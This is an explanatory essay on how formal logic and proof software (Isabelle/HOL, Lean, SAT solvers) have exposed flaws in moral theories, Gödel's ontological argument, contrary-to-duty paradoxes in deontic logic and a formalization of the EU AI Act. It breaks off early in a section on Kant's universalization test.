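# What computational formalization has exposed about flaws in normative theories

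## What formalizing a moral theory involves and what it can reveal

A normative theory is a general account of which acts are right, or of which outcomes are better than others. Examples include utilitarianism, the view that people should promote overall well-being, and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. Philosophers mostly write their theories in ordinary prose and test them on examples. Formalizing a theory means restating it in a language exact enough to prove or compute what follows from it. Economists and philosophers have long done this with pen and paper, and more recently logicians have done it with software that searches for proofs and checks them.

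Formalizing a moral theory is slow, but it is worthwhile because gaps can go unnoticed in prose. Two readers may accept the same sentence but interpret it differently, and several attractive principles may conflict in a case nobody has considered.

### From a sentence to a rule

The principle "make things go as well as possible" is close to the core of utilitarianism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* notes that although the theory has only one evaluative principle, nobody can understand that principle without first settling several other questions. Writing the principle formally raises those questions one at a time.

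A formal theory needs a list of everything the agent can do, and the moral principle being formalized does not supply one. For example, a town councillor might have enough money to build a clinic, a school or a park, but only one of them. Whoever formalizes the principle must decide whether "build the school, then resign" is a separate option, and whether the clinic is available to her if she knows that her successors will abandon it half-built. These decisions matter because an act can be the best on a short list and a poor choice on a longer one.

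A formal version must also give each option an outcome that can be better or worse, but the principle doesn't specify whose lives count, how far into the future to look, or how to handle uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually handled with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A clinic that is certain to bring 10 units of benefit has an expected value of 10. A school with an even chance of bringing 30 units or nothing has an expected value of 15. A councillor who goes by expected value builds the school, even though there is a 50% chance that it turns out worse than the clinic would have. Utilitarians disagree about whether she followed the principle, so the online guide *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes "expectational" from "objective" versions of the theory.

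The outcomes now need a ranking, which is a relation "at least as good as" between pairs of them. If the clinic is at least as good as the school and the school is not at least as good as the clinic, the clinic is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. Theorists commonly ask two things of a ranking:

- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A clinic that is at least as good as the school, which is at least as good as the park, must be at least as good as the park.
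- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. If this fails for the clinic and the school in both directions, the two are incomparable and the ranking is incomplete.

Completeness is often unnecessary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person choosing among five objects prefers the first to all the others, and so has no reason to rank the remaining four.

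The last piece is a choice rule, and "as well as possible" has two readings. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, distinguish an *optimal* outcome, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which no alternative is better than. The two coincide when every pair of outcomes can be compared. Suppose, however, that the clinic and the school are both better than the park but can't be compared with each other. Both are then maximal and neither is optimal, so the councillor may build either one if the rule requires a maximal outcome, but no option satisfies the rule if it requires an optimal one.

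The problem gets worse if the theory also defines duty. Deontic logic, the logic of "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", commonly defines something as obligatory when it holds in all the best outcomes. If there are no best outcomes, "all the best outcomes contain a clinic" and "all the best outcomes lack a clinic" are both true, because neither has a counterexample. The councillor then has a duty to build the clinic and a duty not to build it. Logicians prevent this by adding a condition that a best outcome exists whenever there are any outcomes to choose from. I doubt that many readers of the original sentence would have noticed that it needed this condition.

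Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, turned the principle into an algorithm. For each person an act would affect, it multiplies the intensity of that person's pleasure or displeasure (say, from −2 to 2) by its duration in days and by its probability. It then adds up the products and picks the act with the highest total. This settles most of what the prose principle leaves open, but it also commits the user to specific trade-offs. One day of pleasure at intensity 2 counts as much as two days at intensity 1, and one person's day of misery at −2 is cancelled out by a mildly pleasant day, at intensity 1, for each of two others. People who like the prose principle may object to either trade-off.

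The Andersons expected such friction to help philosophy. Programmers have to face details that a theorist can skip, so programming ethics should expose faults in ethical theories. They liked to cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark at a 2006 conference in Laval, France, that "AI makes Philosophy honest." Their own best-known result, described in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, concerns whether a doctor should challenge a patient who refuses treatment. Scoring three duties by degree gave 18 possible types of case. From the ethicists' agreed answers to four of them, a learning program extracted a principle that gave the right answer in the other 14. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated the principle before, but it refuted no existing theory. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) survey programs based on Kant, act utilitarianism and much else,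 and still write only that the field "may" contribute to ethics. The Andersons' prediction has held up better in the work of people who wrote theories down as axioms and worked out what followed.

### Proofs, models and conditions that clash

An axiom, or condition, is a requirement stated precisely enough to serve as a premise. A proof is a finite sequence of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the premises or earlier steps. A set of statements is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. You can show consistency by producing a model, which is a concrete case in which all the statements are true.

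The town projects illustrate all of this. Consider four statements:

1. The clinic is better than the school.
2. The school is better than the park.
3. The park is better than the clinic.
4. "At least as good as" is transitive.

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that the clinic is at least as good as the park. Statement 3 rules that out, which proves that the four are inconsistent. If statement 3 is removed, the other three are consistent. They are all true when the clinic gets 3 points, the school 2 and the park 1, so those points are a model. Removing 1 or 2 instead also leaves three consistent statements, which can be shown with different points. Removing 4 does too, because the first three statements are true of a ranking that runs in a circle.

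This is a small impossibility theorem, a proof that nothing can meet all the conditions on a given list. The most famous is Kenneth Arrow's, about combining many people's rankings into one. Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up at least one condition, but the proof gives no reason for picking one over another. That takes a separate argument about which condition is least plausible, and philosophers who accept the proof can disagree about that for decades.

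A condition that contributes to a contradiction can sometimes be weakened rather than abandoned. Parent and Benzmüller examine a puzzle about populations that has led some philosophers to abandon transitivity. They find that some weaker forms of transitivity also avoid the contradiction, while others do not. They also find that, on one reading of "best", the contradiction arises only if the number of possible worlds is finite, an assumption that is easy to overlook. For any impossibility theorem, it is therefore worth checking how much each condition can be weakened and whether the proof relies on an unstated assumption.

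### Four kinds of finding

Formalizing a moral theory can produce four kinds of findings: impossibility theorems, contradictions, unwelcome consequences and computational demands. Each challenges the theory in a different way.

A contradiction is the most serious problem that formalization can reveal, because in classical logic everything follows from it. *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, gives an example from data protection. A company must process personal data lawfully. It must erase data that it has processed unlawfully, and an agreement obliges it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. It has processed some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, these statements yield a contradiction, from which any duty follows, including a duty to "kill the boss". The example has the same structure as Chisholm's paradox, a classic puzzle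 about duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. The same rules produce no contradiction in two other deontic logics. A contradiction therefore shows that something has to change, but the fault may lie in the logic rather than the theory.

An unwelcome consequence does not make a theory inconsistent. Defenders who discover one may revise the theory or accept the consequence. The more certain they are that the consequence is false, the more the discovery matters.

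The amount of computation a theory requires affects whether an agent can use it. Comparing three projects is easy, but a plan made up of 40 yes-or-no decisions has about 1.1 trillion versions. A computer that checks a billion versions a second needs about 18 minutes to check them all. With 80 decisions, it needs about 38 million years. Clever methods often avoid checking every version, so a problem with many options isn't necessarily intractable. But where no manageable method exists, an agent may be unable to find the right act even though the theory defines it.

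### What the software does

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof. The user writes definitions, axioms and a claim, then supplies the steps, and the program rejects any step that does not follow. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, describe the tools that come with Isabelle/HOL, including Sledgehammer, which passes a claim to outside programs that search for proofs automatically. Isabelle then tries to rebuild any proof they find with its own trusted methods. This sometimes fails, and a person then has to write the proof out.

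Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, searches for small concrete cases. It can show that the axioms are consistent by finding a case in which they are all true, or refute a conjecture by finding one in which the axioms are true and the conjecture is false. If it finds no such case, that settles little, because one may exist that is larger than any it tried.

A SAT solver takes a simpler input, a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for a way of setting the variables that makes the formula true. If there is none, a solver that searches completely can prove that. The town example needs six variables, one for each claim of the form "this project is at least as good as that one". Statements 1 to 3 fix the values of all six, but those values violate transitivity, so the solver reports that no setting works.

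Isabelle/HOL's own language, higher-order logic, has no words for "necessarily" or "ought". Nor can a user define "necessarily" directly from truth and falsehood, since two sentences can both be true when only one of them is necessary. The solution is to embed one logic in the other. The user introduces a collection of possible worlds and treats a proposition as a function that returns true or false for each world. "Necessarily p" is then true at world w when p is true at every world v that is accessible from w. In symbols, with R for accessibility:

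□p = λw. ∀v (Rwv → pv)

The part "λw" means "the function that takes a world w and returns the following". Suppose there are two worlds, each accessible from both, and it rains in only one. "Necessarily it rains" is then false at both worlds, and "possibly it rains" is true at both. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, call this a shallow semantic embedding. The modal words are abbreviations for formulas of higher-order logic, so existing provers and model finders can be applied to them directly. To represent duties, Parent and Benzmüller use the best worlds instead of the accessible ones.

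### The flaw in Gödel's proof

The best-known discovery made with these methods concerns God. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down an argument that a God-like being, one with every "positive" property, necessarily exists. This is metaphysics, but it is built much like an axiomatic ethical theory, with an undefined evaluative word and axioms to govern it. Five of its ingredients matter here:

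- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has.
- A thing has *necessary existence* if each of its essences necessarily has an instance.

Nothing has the property of being different from itself, so this property implies every property, again because there is no counterexample. The definition therefore makes it an essence of everything. A thing with necessary existence would need this essence to have an instance, which is impossible. Since nothing can have necessary existence, necessary existence also implies every property. But necessary existence is positive, so every property and its negation are positive, which the first axiom forbids.

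The automatic prover Leo-II detected the inconsistency in 2013, more than forty years after Gödel wrote the manuscript. Kirchner and colleagues explain that it found the self-different property by blind guessing. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that it took a long time to understand and verify the prover's refutation. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close earlier. He saw that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, but he did not point out the inconsistency.

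Adding one clause fixes the flaw. Dana Scott, the logician to whom Gödel had shown his notes, required in his own version that a thing actually have its essence. He thought the addition natural and did not know that it prevented a contradiction. With this clause, Nitpick finds a model consisting of one world and one God-like being. When the mathematician Timothy Chow called the flaw "a minor, fixable bug" on a mailing list, Benzmueller (2022), in the thread *Odifreddi*, answered that as far as he knew nobody had found it before Leo-II. Both seem right, since the bug was small but experts had read the argument for decades without noticing it.

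The repaired argument still implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, so the world could not have differed in any detail. Philosophers call this modal collapse, and many find it unwelcome. Kirchner and colleagues remark that one might read it as a denial of free will, and several authors have rewritten the axioms to avoid it. Unlike the contradiction, modal collapse is a result someone could want, and Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel did.

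### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

Leo-II found the contradiction, and people then worked out what it was. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already discovered modal collapse, and the provers confirmed his result. Arrow and most others who proved the classic impossibility theorems worked by hand. Machine checking means relying on the checking program instead of the care of a proof's author and readers. Finding a result is a separate task from checking it. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller 2026) rebuilds the whole study in Lean, whose core has no model finder and nothing like Sledgehammer. It therefore mostly re-proves known results, and it describes exploring an open question in Lean as "a different kind of work".

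No program can check whether a formula means what the philosopher meant. Isabelle accepts a proof of a contradiction from Gödel's written definition of essence and a proof of God's existence from Scott's, but it can't determine which definition was Gödel's considered view. Benzmüller and Scott note that the clause missing from the written definition appears in some of Gödel's earlier papers, and they leave open whether he dropped it on purpose. For the Lean version, Benzmüller had a program compare 548 statements with their Isabelle originals, and every pair matched. A program could do this because both versions were already formal. People still have to read and judge whether the first formula matches Gödel's manuscript, or whether a choice rule matches "make things go as well as possible".

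## Duties in logic: how ordinary obligations turn into contradictions

Standard deontic logic, where most introductions still start, adapts the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly" to duties, because "obligatory" and "permitted" seem to behave in much the same way. In this system, some ordinary statements about duty lead to absurd conclusions. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four everyday sentences that contradict each other when written in its notation. Logicians have proposed repairs ever since, and some of the repairs have turned out to have similar faults.

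### Standard deontic logic

The logic adds one symbol, O, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". O(p) means "it is obligatory that p". An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it isn't forbidden. "If p, then q", written p → q, is false when p is true and q is false, and true in every other case. So "if Jones is in Paris, the moon is made of cheese" is true whenever Jones is somewhere else. Logicians call this kind of "if" the material conditional, and it causes many of the problems in this section.

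Possible worlds supply the meaning of O, as they do for "necessarily". From the standpoint of any given world, some worlds are ideal: everything that is obligatory in the given world happens in them. O(p) is true if p is true in all the ideal worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), which traces the system to a 1951 proposal by Georg Henrik von Wright, lists two axioms and a rule:

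- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If "if p, then q" is obligatory, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too.
- D: O(p) → not-O(not-p). If p is obligatory, its opposite is not. This holds because there is always at least one ideal world, and p can't be both true and false in it.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then O(p). "It ought to be that it either rains or doesn't" is an odd thing to assert, and most logicians accept the rule only as a convenience.

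K and necessitation together give an inheritance rule: if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q). If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives O(p) → O(q). In terms of worlds, if p is true in every ideal world, then so is anything p implies.

### Posting a letter and murdering gently

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross found an odd consequence of inheritance. Suppose you ought to post a letter. "You post the letter" implies "you post the letter or burn it", because an "or" sentence is true whenever either half is true. By inheritance, you ought to post the letter or burn it. In English, that sounds like a choice, as if you could do your duty by burning the letter.

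Ross's result doesn't make the logic inconsistent. Burning the letter satisfies the weaker duty to post it or burn it, but still breaks the stronger duty to post it, so the logic doesn't permit burning it. The result does suggest that O(p) means something weaker than "you ought to", since people who say "you ought to post it or burn it" normally mean that either would do.

James Forrester's example, from 1984, is harder to live with. It has three premises:

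1. Doe ought not to kill his mother: O(not-kill).
2. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently: kill → O(kill gently).
3. He kills her.

Premises 2 and 3 give O(kill gently). Killing someone gently implies killing them, so O(kill) follows by inheritance. Doe now has a duty to kill his mother and a duty not to, which axiom D rules out.

Ross's and Forrester's derivations both depend on inheritance, so giving up that rule would block them, but Chisholm's paradox arises without it.

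### Chisholm's four sentences

Chisholm's example concerns a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

This is an ordinary situation. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies because someone has broken another duty, and such duties are common. People who break promises ought to apologise, and people who return library books late ought to pay the fine. The most direct translation of the four sentences is:

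1. O(go)
2. O(go → tell)
3. not-go → O(not-tell)
4. not-go

Applying K to formulas 1 and 2 gives O(tell). Formulas 3 and 4 give O(not-tell) by modus ponens, which infers q from "if p, then q" and p. Under D, O(tell) and O(not-tell) can't both be true, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

The obvious suspect is the translation. Sentence 2 has O outside the conditional and sentence 3 has it inside, and English hardly marks the difference. There are four ways of placing the O's:

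| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O(go → tell) | not-go → O(not-tell) | contradiction |
| O(go → tell) | O(not-go → not-tell) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| go → O(tell) | not-go → O(not-tell) | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| go → O(tell) | O(not-go → not-tell) | both of these happen |

The last three are consistent, but they lose some of the original meaning. "Jones goes" implies "if Jones doesn't go, then he doesn't tell", because a material conditional with a false if-part is true. By inheritance, O(go) therefore implies O(not-go → not-tell). It also implies O(not-go → tell), so the formula can't express what sentence 3 adds to sentence 1. Sentence 2 has a similar problem when O applies only to the then-part. Since Jones doesn't go, "go → O(tell)" is true, but so is "go → O(rob the neighbours)".

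In English the four sentences are independent. Someone could know that Jones ought to go without knowing whether he should keep quiet if he stays at home. So a good translation has to keep the sentences both consistent and independent, and none of the four translations does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports almost universal agreement that no combination of O and the material conditional can represent a sentence like the third.

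A further problem affects even some of the consistent versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains it with a broken promise. You ought to keep your promise to help a friend on Friday, and if you don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday. You break the promise. In standard deontic logic two duties always combine into one, so you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. It is consistent, but nobody would accept it as a description of your duties.

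### One conflict makes everything obligatory

Since D turns the clash into a contradiction, a logician might drop D. Some philosophers would welcome that anyway, because they think people sometimes do have conflicting duties. Without D, Jones would have both a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, and the logic would remain consistent.

Unfortunately the conflict spreads. Let r be any statement at all, such as "Jones burns down the village".

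1. "Jones tells" implies "if Jones doesn't tell, then r", because the if-part is false.
2. By inheritance, O(tell) gives O(not-tell → r).
3. K and O(not-tell) then give O(r).

By this argument, Jones ought to burn down the village. If we replace r with "Jones doesn't burn down the village", the same argument implies that he also ought not to, so everything is both obligatory and forbidden. This is called deontic explosion. It requires only a single conflict between duties, whereas the duty to "kill the boss" in the data protection example required a contradiction.

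Without D, a world may have no ideal worlds, which causes the same trouble as a ranking with no best outcome. A logic that can represent real moral dilemmas must therefore weaken K or necessitation as well. Dropping D is a poor answer to Chisholm in any case, because his four sentences don't describe a dilemma. Jones has failed in one duty, but it is clear enough what he should do about telling.

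### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal ones and the rest. It therefore gives no guidance to someone who has already done wrong, because all the worlds still open to him are equally non-ideal. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds from better to worse, and Lennart Åqvist later developed the idea into a family of logics whose weakest member is system E.

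System E has a new operator for conditional duties. O(q | p), read "if p, then q is obligatory", is true when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. *Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2019) defines these best worlds as the ones at least as good as every other world where p is true. An unconditional duty is one that holds in the best worlds overall.

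The simplest way to see how this deals with Chisholm is to give points to the four things that Jones can do:

| What Jones does | Points |
| --- | --- |
| goes and tells | 4 |
| goes without telling | 3 |
| stays at home and doesn't tell | 2 |
| stays at home after telling them he is coming | 1 |

In the best world overall Jones goes, so he ought to go. In the best world in which he goes, he tells, so if he goes he ought to tell. In the best world in which he stays at home he doesn't tell, so if he stays he ought not to tell. All three duties still hold when we add that he stays at home, so the four sentences are true together. They are also independent, because changing the scores can make any one of the three duties false while the other sentences stay true. For example, swapping the last two scores makes only sentence 3 false.

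Ranking worlds from best to worst also handles Forrester's case. The best worlds contain no killing, and among the worlds in which Doe kills his mother, the best are those in which he does it gently, so no duty to kill follows. Ross's paradox remains, because a letter that is posted in all the best worlds is also "posted or burned" in all of them.

The drawback is that Jones can no longer work out what he ought to do from a conditional duty and the facts. He doesn't go, and if he doesn't go he ought not to tell, yet in system E we can't conclude that he ought not to tell. His unconditional duty is still to do what he does in the best world overall, which is to go and tell. The missing step, called factual detachment, is the inference from "p" and "if p, then q is obligatory" to "q is obligatory". Deontic detachment reaches the same conclusion from "p is obligatory" and "if p, then q is obligatory".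 A logic that allows both without restriction gives Jones a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, so most logicians have chosen one and restricted or rejected the other.

Forrester's example is a good reason to be cautious about factual detachment. If Doe is going to kill his mother tomorrow but could easily refrain, it is hard to believe that he now has a duty to kill her gently. Many who work with ranked worlds therefore allow detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. A logic that does this needs an account of what is settled and when, which the ranking alone doesn't provide.

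System E also places no restrictions on the ranking, which might be circular or have no best worlds for some condition. *Automated Verification of Deontic Correspondences in Isabelle/HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2022) describes stronger systems that restrict it. System F requires a best world for every condition that could be true, which restores a version of D and so rules out conflicts of duty under any such condition. System G also requires the ranking to be transitive. These choices matter most when the ranking is in dispute, as in the population puzzle to which Parent and Benzmüller have applied system E.

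### Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones wanted to recover the practical advice that system E leaves out. Between 1997 and 2022 they published a series of logics in which duties depend on a context, meaning a set of worlds still open. They distinguish what is fixed given the decisions people have made from what would be fixed whatever they decided, with a separate kind of duty for each.

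In the promise example, suppose you have decided not to help your friend but still could. Your ideal obligation is to help her and not apologise, but your actual obligation, given your decision, is to apologise. No contradiction follows, because the logic represents the two kinds of obligation with different operators and D applies to each separately. The logic also avoids the pragmatic oddity and gives the two conditional sentences the same form.

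The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. "Ought" doesn't seem to mean different things in "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologise". Both look like ordinary duties that apply at different times. It is also unclear which kind of duty should guide you. You can't act on both, since you can't both apologise and not apologise. If neither kind guides action, the logic is of little practical use.

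A more serious problem lies in the conditions that govern which duties hold in which contexts. Three of them are:

- (b) Only what happens inside the context matters. If two statements are true in exactly the same worlds of a context, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
- (d) If something is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either it happens or the world lies outside the original context.
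- (e) A duty that applies in a context still applies in any narrower context in which someone could fulfil it.

Each looks reasonable, but Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proves that together they are disastrous. His proof is general, but it is easier to follow with Jones and some unrelated act, such as singing:

1. Jones ought to go.
2. Narrow the context to the worlds in which he goes or doesn't sing. He can still go, so by (e) he still ought to.
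3. Widen the context to all worlds again. By (d), it is obligatory that either he goes or the world lies outside the narrower context, which happens only if he stays at home and sings. That amounts to "he goes or he sings".
4. Narrow the context to the worlds in which he stays at home. He can still make "he goes or he sings" true by singing, so by (e) it is still obligatory.
5. In these worlds he never goes, so "he goes or he sings" is true exactly when "he sings" is. By (b), he ought to sing.

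In this logic, breaking a duty creates a duty to do anything else that is still possible. If Jones has a duty to help his neighbours and doesn't, it follows that he ought to sing, that he ought not to sing, and that he ought to rob a bank. Kjos-Hanssen calls the result "patently absurd".

Kjos-Hanssen had found an earlier version of the problem in 1996, in a philosophy term paper that Jones advised at the University of Oslo. Carmo and Jones responded by weakening a condition about combining duties, but the later proof never uses that condition. Kjos-Hanssen argues that (d) and (e) belong to different senses of "obligatory". Condition (d) suits a looser sense, in which anything true in all the ideal worlds of a context is obligatory, including "he posts the letter or burns it". Condition (e) suits a stricter sense, in which the only obligatory thing is what is true in all the ideal worlds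 and no others.

Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that a limited form of explosion follows from the revised conditions too. The new argument uses (b), (e) and a condition (f), under which anything that is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the two combined. James is taking an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F:

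1. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. By (b), if it is A or B, it ought to be "A or C", because C isn't available and the extra words change nothing. For the same reason, if it is C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
3. By (f), if it is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. By (e), if it is B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C", since a C is still possible.
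5. By (b), if it is B, C or D, it ought to be C.

A student who can't get an A therefore has a duty to get a C, even though a B is available. This conclusion doesn't follow in system E because step 4 fails. The best of B, C and D is B, and "A or C" is false there. When the context narrows, duties in system E depend on the best world that remains, whereas under (e) an old duty stays in force as long as any way of fulfilling it remains, however bad.

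Kjos-Hanssen verified his results in Lean, including a complete classification of the finite models of Carmo and Jones's strongest 1997 system. There are only three kinds of model. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, the only obligatory things are bound to happen anyway. In the third, a single world is forbidden, and the only real duty is to avoid it.

Those models are too few for ethics. Jones can go or stay, and he can tell or not tell, which makes four worlds. "Jones goes" excludes two of them, but a duty in the 1997 system can exclude at most one, so even Chisholm's first sentence can't be true in it. A model finder would have quickly confirmed that the system is consistent, but only a description of all its models showed how little it could express. Lean also confirmed that none of the five conditions follows from the other four. Software helped with the discovery too,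 since Kjos-Hanssen found the argument about grades by studying the output of a script he had written for the algebra program Maple.

### Rules that can give way

Other logicians blame a different assumption, that a norm is a statement which is either true or false. In input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, a norm pairs a condition with what becomes obligatory under it. The input is the facts, and the output is the obligations that follow from them under the norms.

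*Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL*, a paper by Farjami and Pasetto for a July 2026 workshop, builds a version of this logic in Isabelle and tests it on Chisholm's example. The norms are (always, go), (go, tell) and (not-go, not-tell), and the input is the fact that Jones doesn't go. One of the basic versions of the logic outputs "go", which triggers "tell", while the input triggers "not-tell", so the conflict returns.

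The constrained version first finds the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. "Go" is inconsistent with Jones staying at home, so the first norm is removed. The other two produce only "not-tell", which is the advice Jones needs. Sometimes there are several largest sets, for example when two norms conflict and removing either would restore consistency. A cautious user then accepts only the duties that every set produces, while a bolder one accepts those that at least one set produces.

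*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) proposes a similar solution, in which rules hold by default and a duty follows from them only if it is consistent with the facts. A manager who hasn't reviewed the budget ought not to submit it. Her duty to review it follows only when the facts don't settle whether she has. Similarly, in Forrester's case, someone who kills ought to kill gently, and the duty not to kill holds when no facts are assumed.

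Both approaches give sensible advice, but neither records wrongdoing. Once Jones has stayed at home, his duty to go is no longer among the conclusions, so the output doesn't show that he has broken it. To find that out, someone has to rerun the derivation without the fact that he stayed. This may be acceptable for a program that only has to choose the next step, but a court would want to know at once both what Jones should do now and whether he broke his duty.

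*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming (ASP), in which a program searches for scenarios that satisfy a set of rules. The paper treats a duty as a constraint that rules scenarios out unless an exception overrides it, and never as a premise for deriving further duties, which blocks the derivation of O(tell) from O(go). It argues that since people handle these paradoxes easily, a solution in logic should be simple too. That is a fair complaint about Carmo and Jones's system, but people may find the cases easy because they know a lot about neighbours and promises that isn't in the four sentences.

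Temporal logics attach times to duties instead. If you promise to do something by Friday, you ought to do it by then, and if Friday passes and you haven't, you ought to apologise. The two duties never apply at the same time. This works well for promises and apologies, but less well for Chisholm's own example, because Jones has to tell his neighbours he is coming before he goes, when he could still go. It doesn't help with rules that have no order in time. A village might forbid fences but require any fence that exists to be white, and both rules apply at once to the owner of a green fence.

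### The EU's AI Act in Isabelle

Laws are full of contrary-to-duty obligations, since much of any law concerns what must happen after someone has broken it. Article 16 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges providers to make sure that their high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. If they have reason to think that a system doesn't, Article 20 obliges them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

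*Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (Lawniczak 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, encodes an example from the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems must comply with the Act, and the provider must inform the authorities if a system doesn't comply but must not inform them if it does. In the example, one system doesn't comply. In standard deontic logic, Isabelle's provers derived a contradiction from these statements, and then a duty for the system to "kill everyone". In Carmo and Jones's logic, the same statements were consistent. The provers proved that the provider must inform the authorities, and they found no proof of a duty to kill everyone.

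This is good evidence against standard deontic logic, and weaker evidence for its replacement. The thesis lists the conditions of the logic it used, including (b), (d) and (e), the three that Kjos-Hanssen proved to be in conflict. It follows that if the system doesn't comply, it ought to kill everyone, provided this is possible. Lawniczak tested only the unconditional version of that duty, which doesn't follow. Her model rules out a contradiction, but not absurd conditional duties.

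The contradiction in standard deontic logic also depends on a rule that isn't in the draft Act. Lawniczak inferred that providers must not inform the authorities about a system that complies, in order to complete Chisholm's pattern. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), a later paper by Lawniczak and Christoph Benzmüller, infers a similar rule about corrective action, and notes that someone had suggested reading the rule as "need not" instead of "must not". On that reading, the provider of a compliant system has no duty to act, and the conflict disappears. How one interprets the law's silence therefore matters as much here as the choice of logic.

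Other features of the Act don't fit Chisholm's pattern. The duty in Article 20 depends on what the provider has reason to believe, not on whether the system is actually at fault. Under Article 36, when a body that certifies AI systems fails in its duties, the authority that supervises it has to act. Lawniczak tried a logic that covers both agents and time, but Nitpick couldn't find a model of it, presumably because all its models are infinite. Adding agents to Carmo and Jones's logic worked better, but the more flexible of the two versions had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. Article 5's outright prohibitions caused no difficulty, even in standard deontic logic.

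### Is the fault in the ethics or in the logic?

The points for Jones's four options make all four sentences in Chisholm's paradox true together, so the sentences are consistent and the contradiction must come from their translation into logic. The paradox therefore doesn't prove that talk about duties is incoherent, as someone who distrusts duty-based ethics might think. The points also don't involve the concept of duty. A utilitarian who cares only about outcomes would agree that Jones should go, that he should tell if he goes, and that he should keep quiet if he doesn't, so if the paradox refuted theories of duty, it would refute utilitarianism as well.

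The first logic was at fault, but that doesn't quite show that the theories are sound. In a 2000 book review that Kjos-Hanssen quotes, the legal theorist Jaap Hage argued that deontic logic has to work out both what would ideally happen and what to do in the world as it is, and that one logic can hardly do both. He thought each new system had only led to new paradoxes. The history of Carmo and Jones's logic supports his view. System E has held up better, mainly because it does less. It determines what would be best under each condition but leaves open which conditions count as settled.

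The repairs also require information that many theories of duty don't contain. System E needs a ranking of wrong acts, which a list of prohibitions doesn't supply. A moralist who holds that all murders are equally forbidden has no grounds for saying that Doe should at least be gentle. A moralist who says this has begun to rank murders and can reasonably be asked for the rest of the ranking. The other logics raise questions that a list doesn't answer, such as whether a duty continues after someone has broken it and whether a person's own decision can count as a settled fact. These are gaps rather than contradictions, and a theory's defenders can fill them in different ways.

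Real dilemmas are the exception, because the conflict comes from the theory itself. Kjos-Hanssen imagines that James has proposed marriage to both Alice and Beatrice, and both have accepted. If a theory implies that he ought to marry each of them, and he can't marry both, its defenders can say that one promise cancels the other, or they can accept the dilemma and adopt a logic in which the conflict doesn't make everything obligatory.

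## Kant's and Gewirth's arguments as consistency tests

A deontic logic determines what follows from a set of duties, but the duties have to come from elsewhere. Immanuel Kant thought he could derive them from reason alone, and so did the American philosopher Alan Gewirth two centuries later. Each argued that people who act wrongly are in some way inconsistent, and software can look for inconsistency.

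### Kant's test, step by step

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tells people to act only on maxims that they can will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, of the form "in these circumstances, I will do this act for this purpose". As a procedure, the test has three steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Suppose that everyone acts on it.
3. Check whether you could act on it in that world without contradiction. If you couldn't, the maxim is forbidden.

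The philosopher Elijah Millgram stresses that the question is whether you *can* will this, not whether you do, so your preferences don't settle it.

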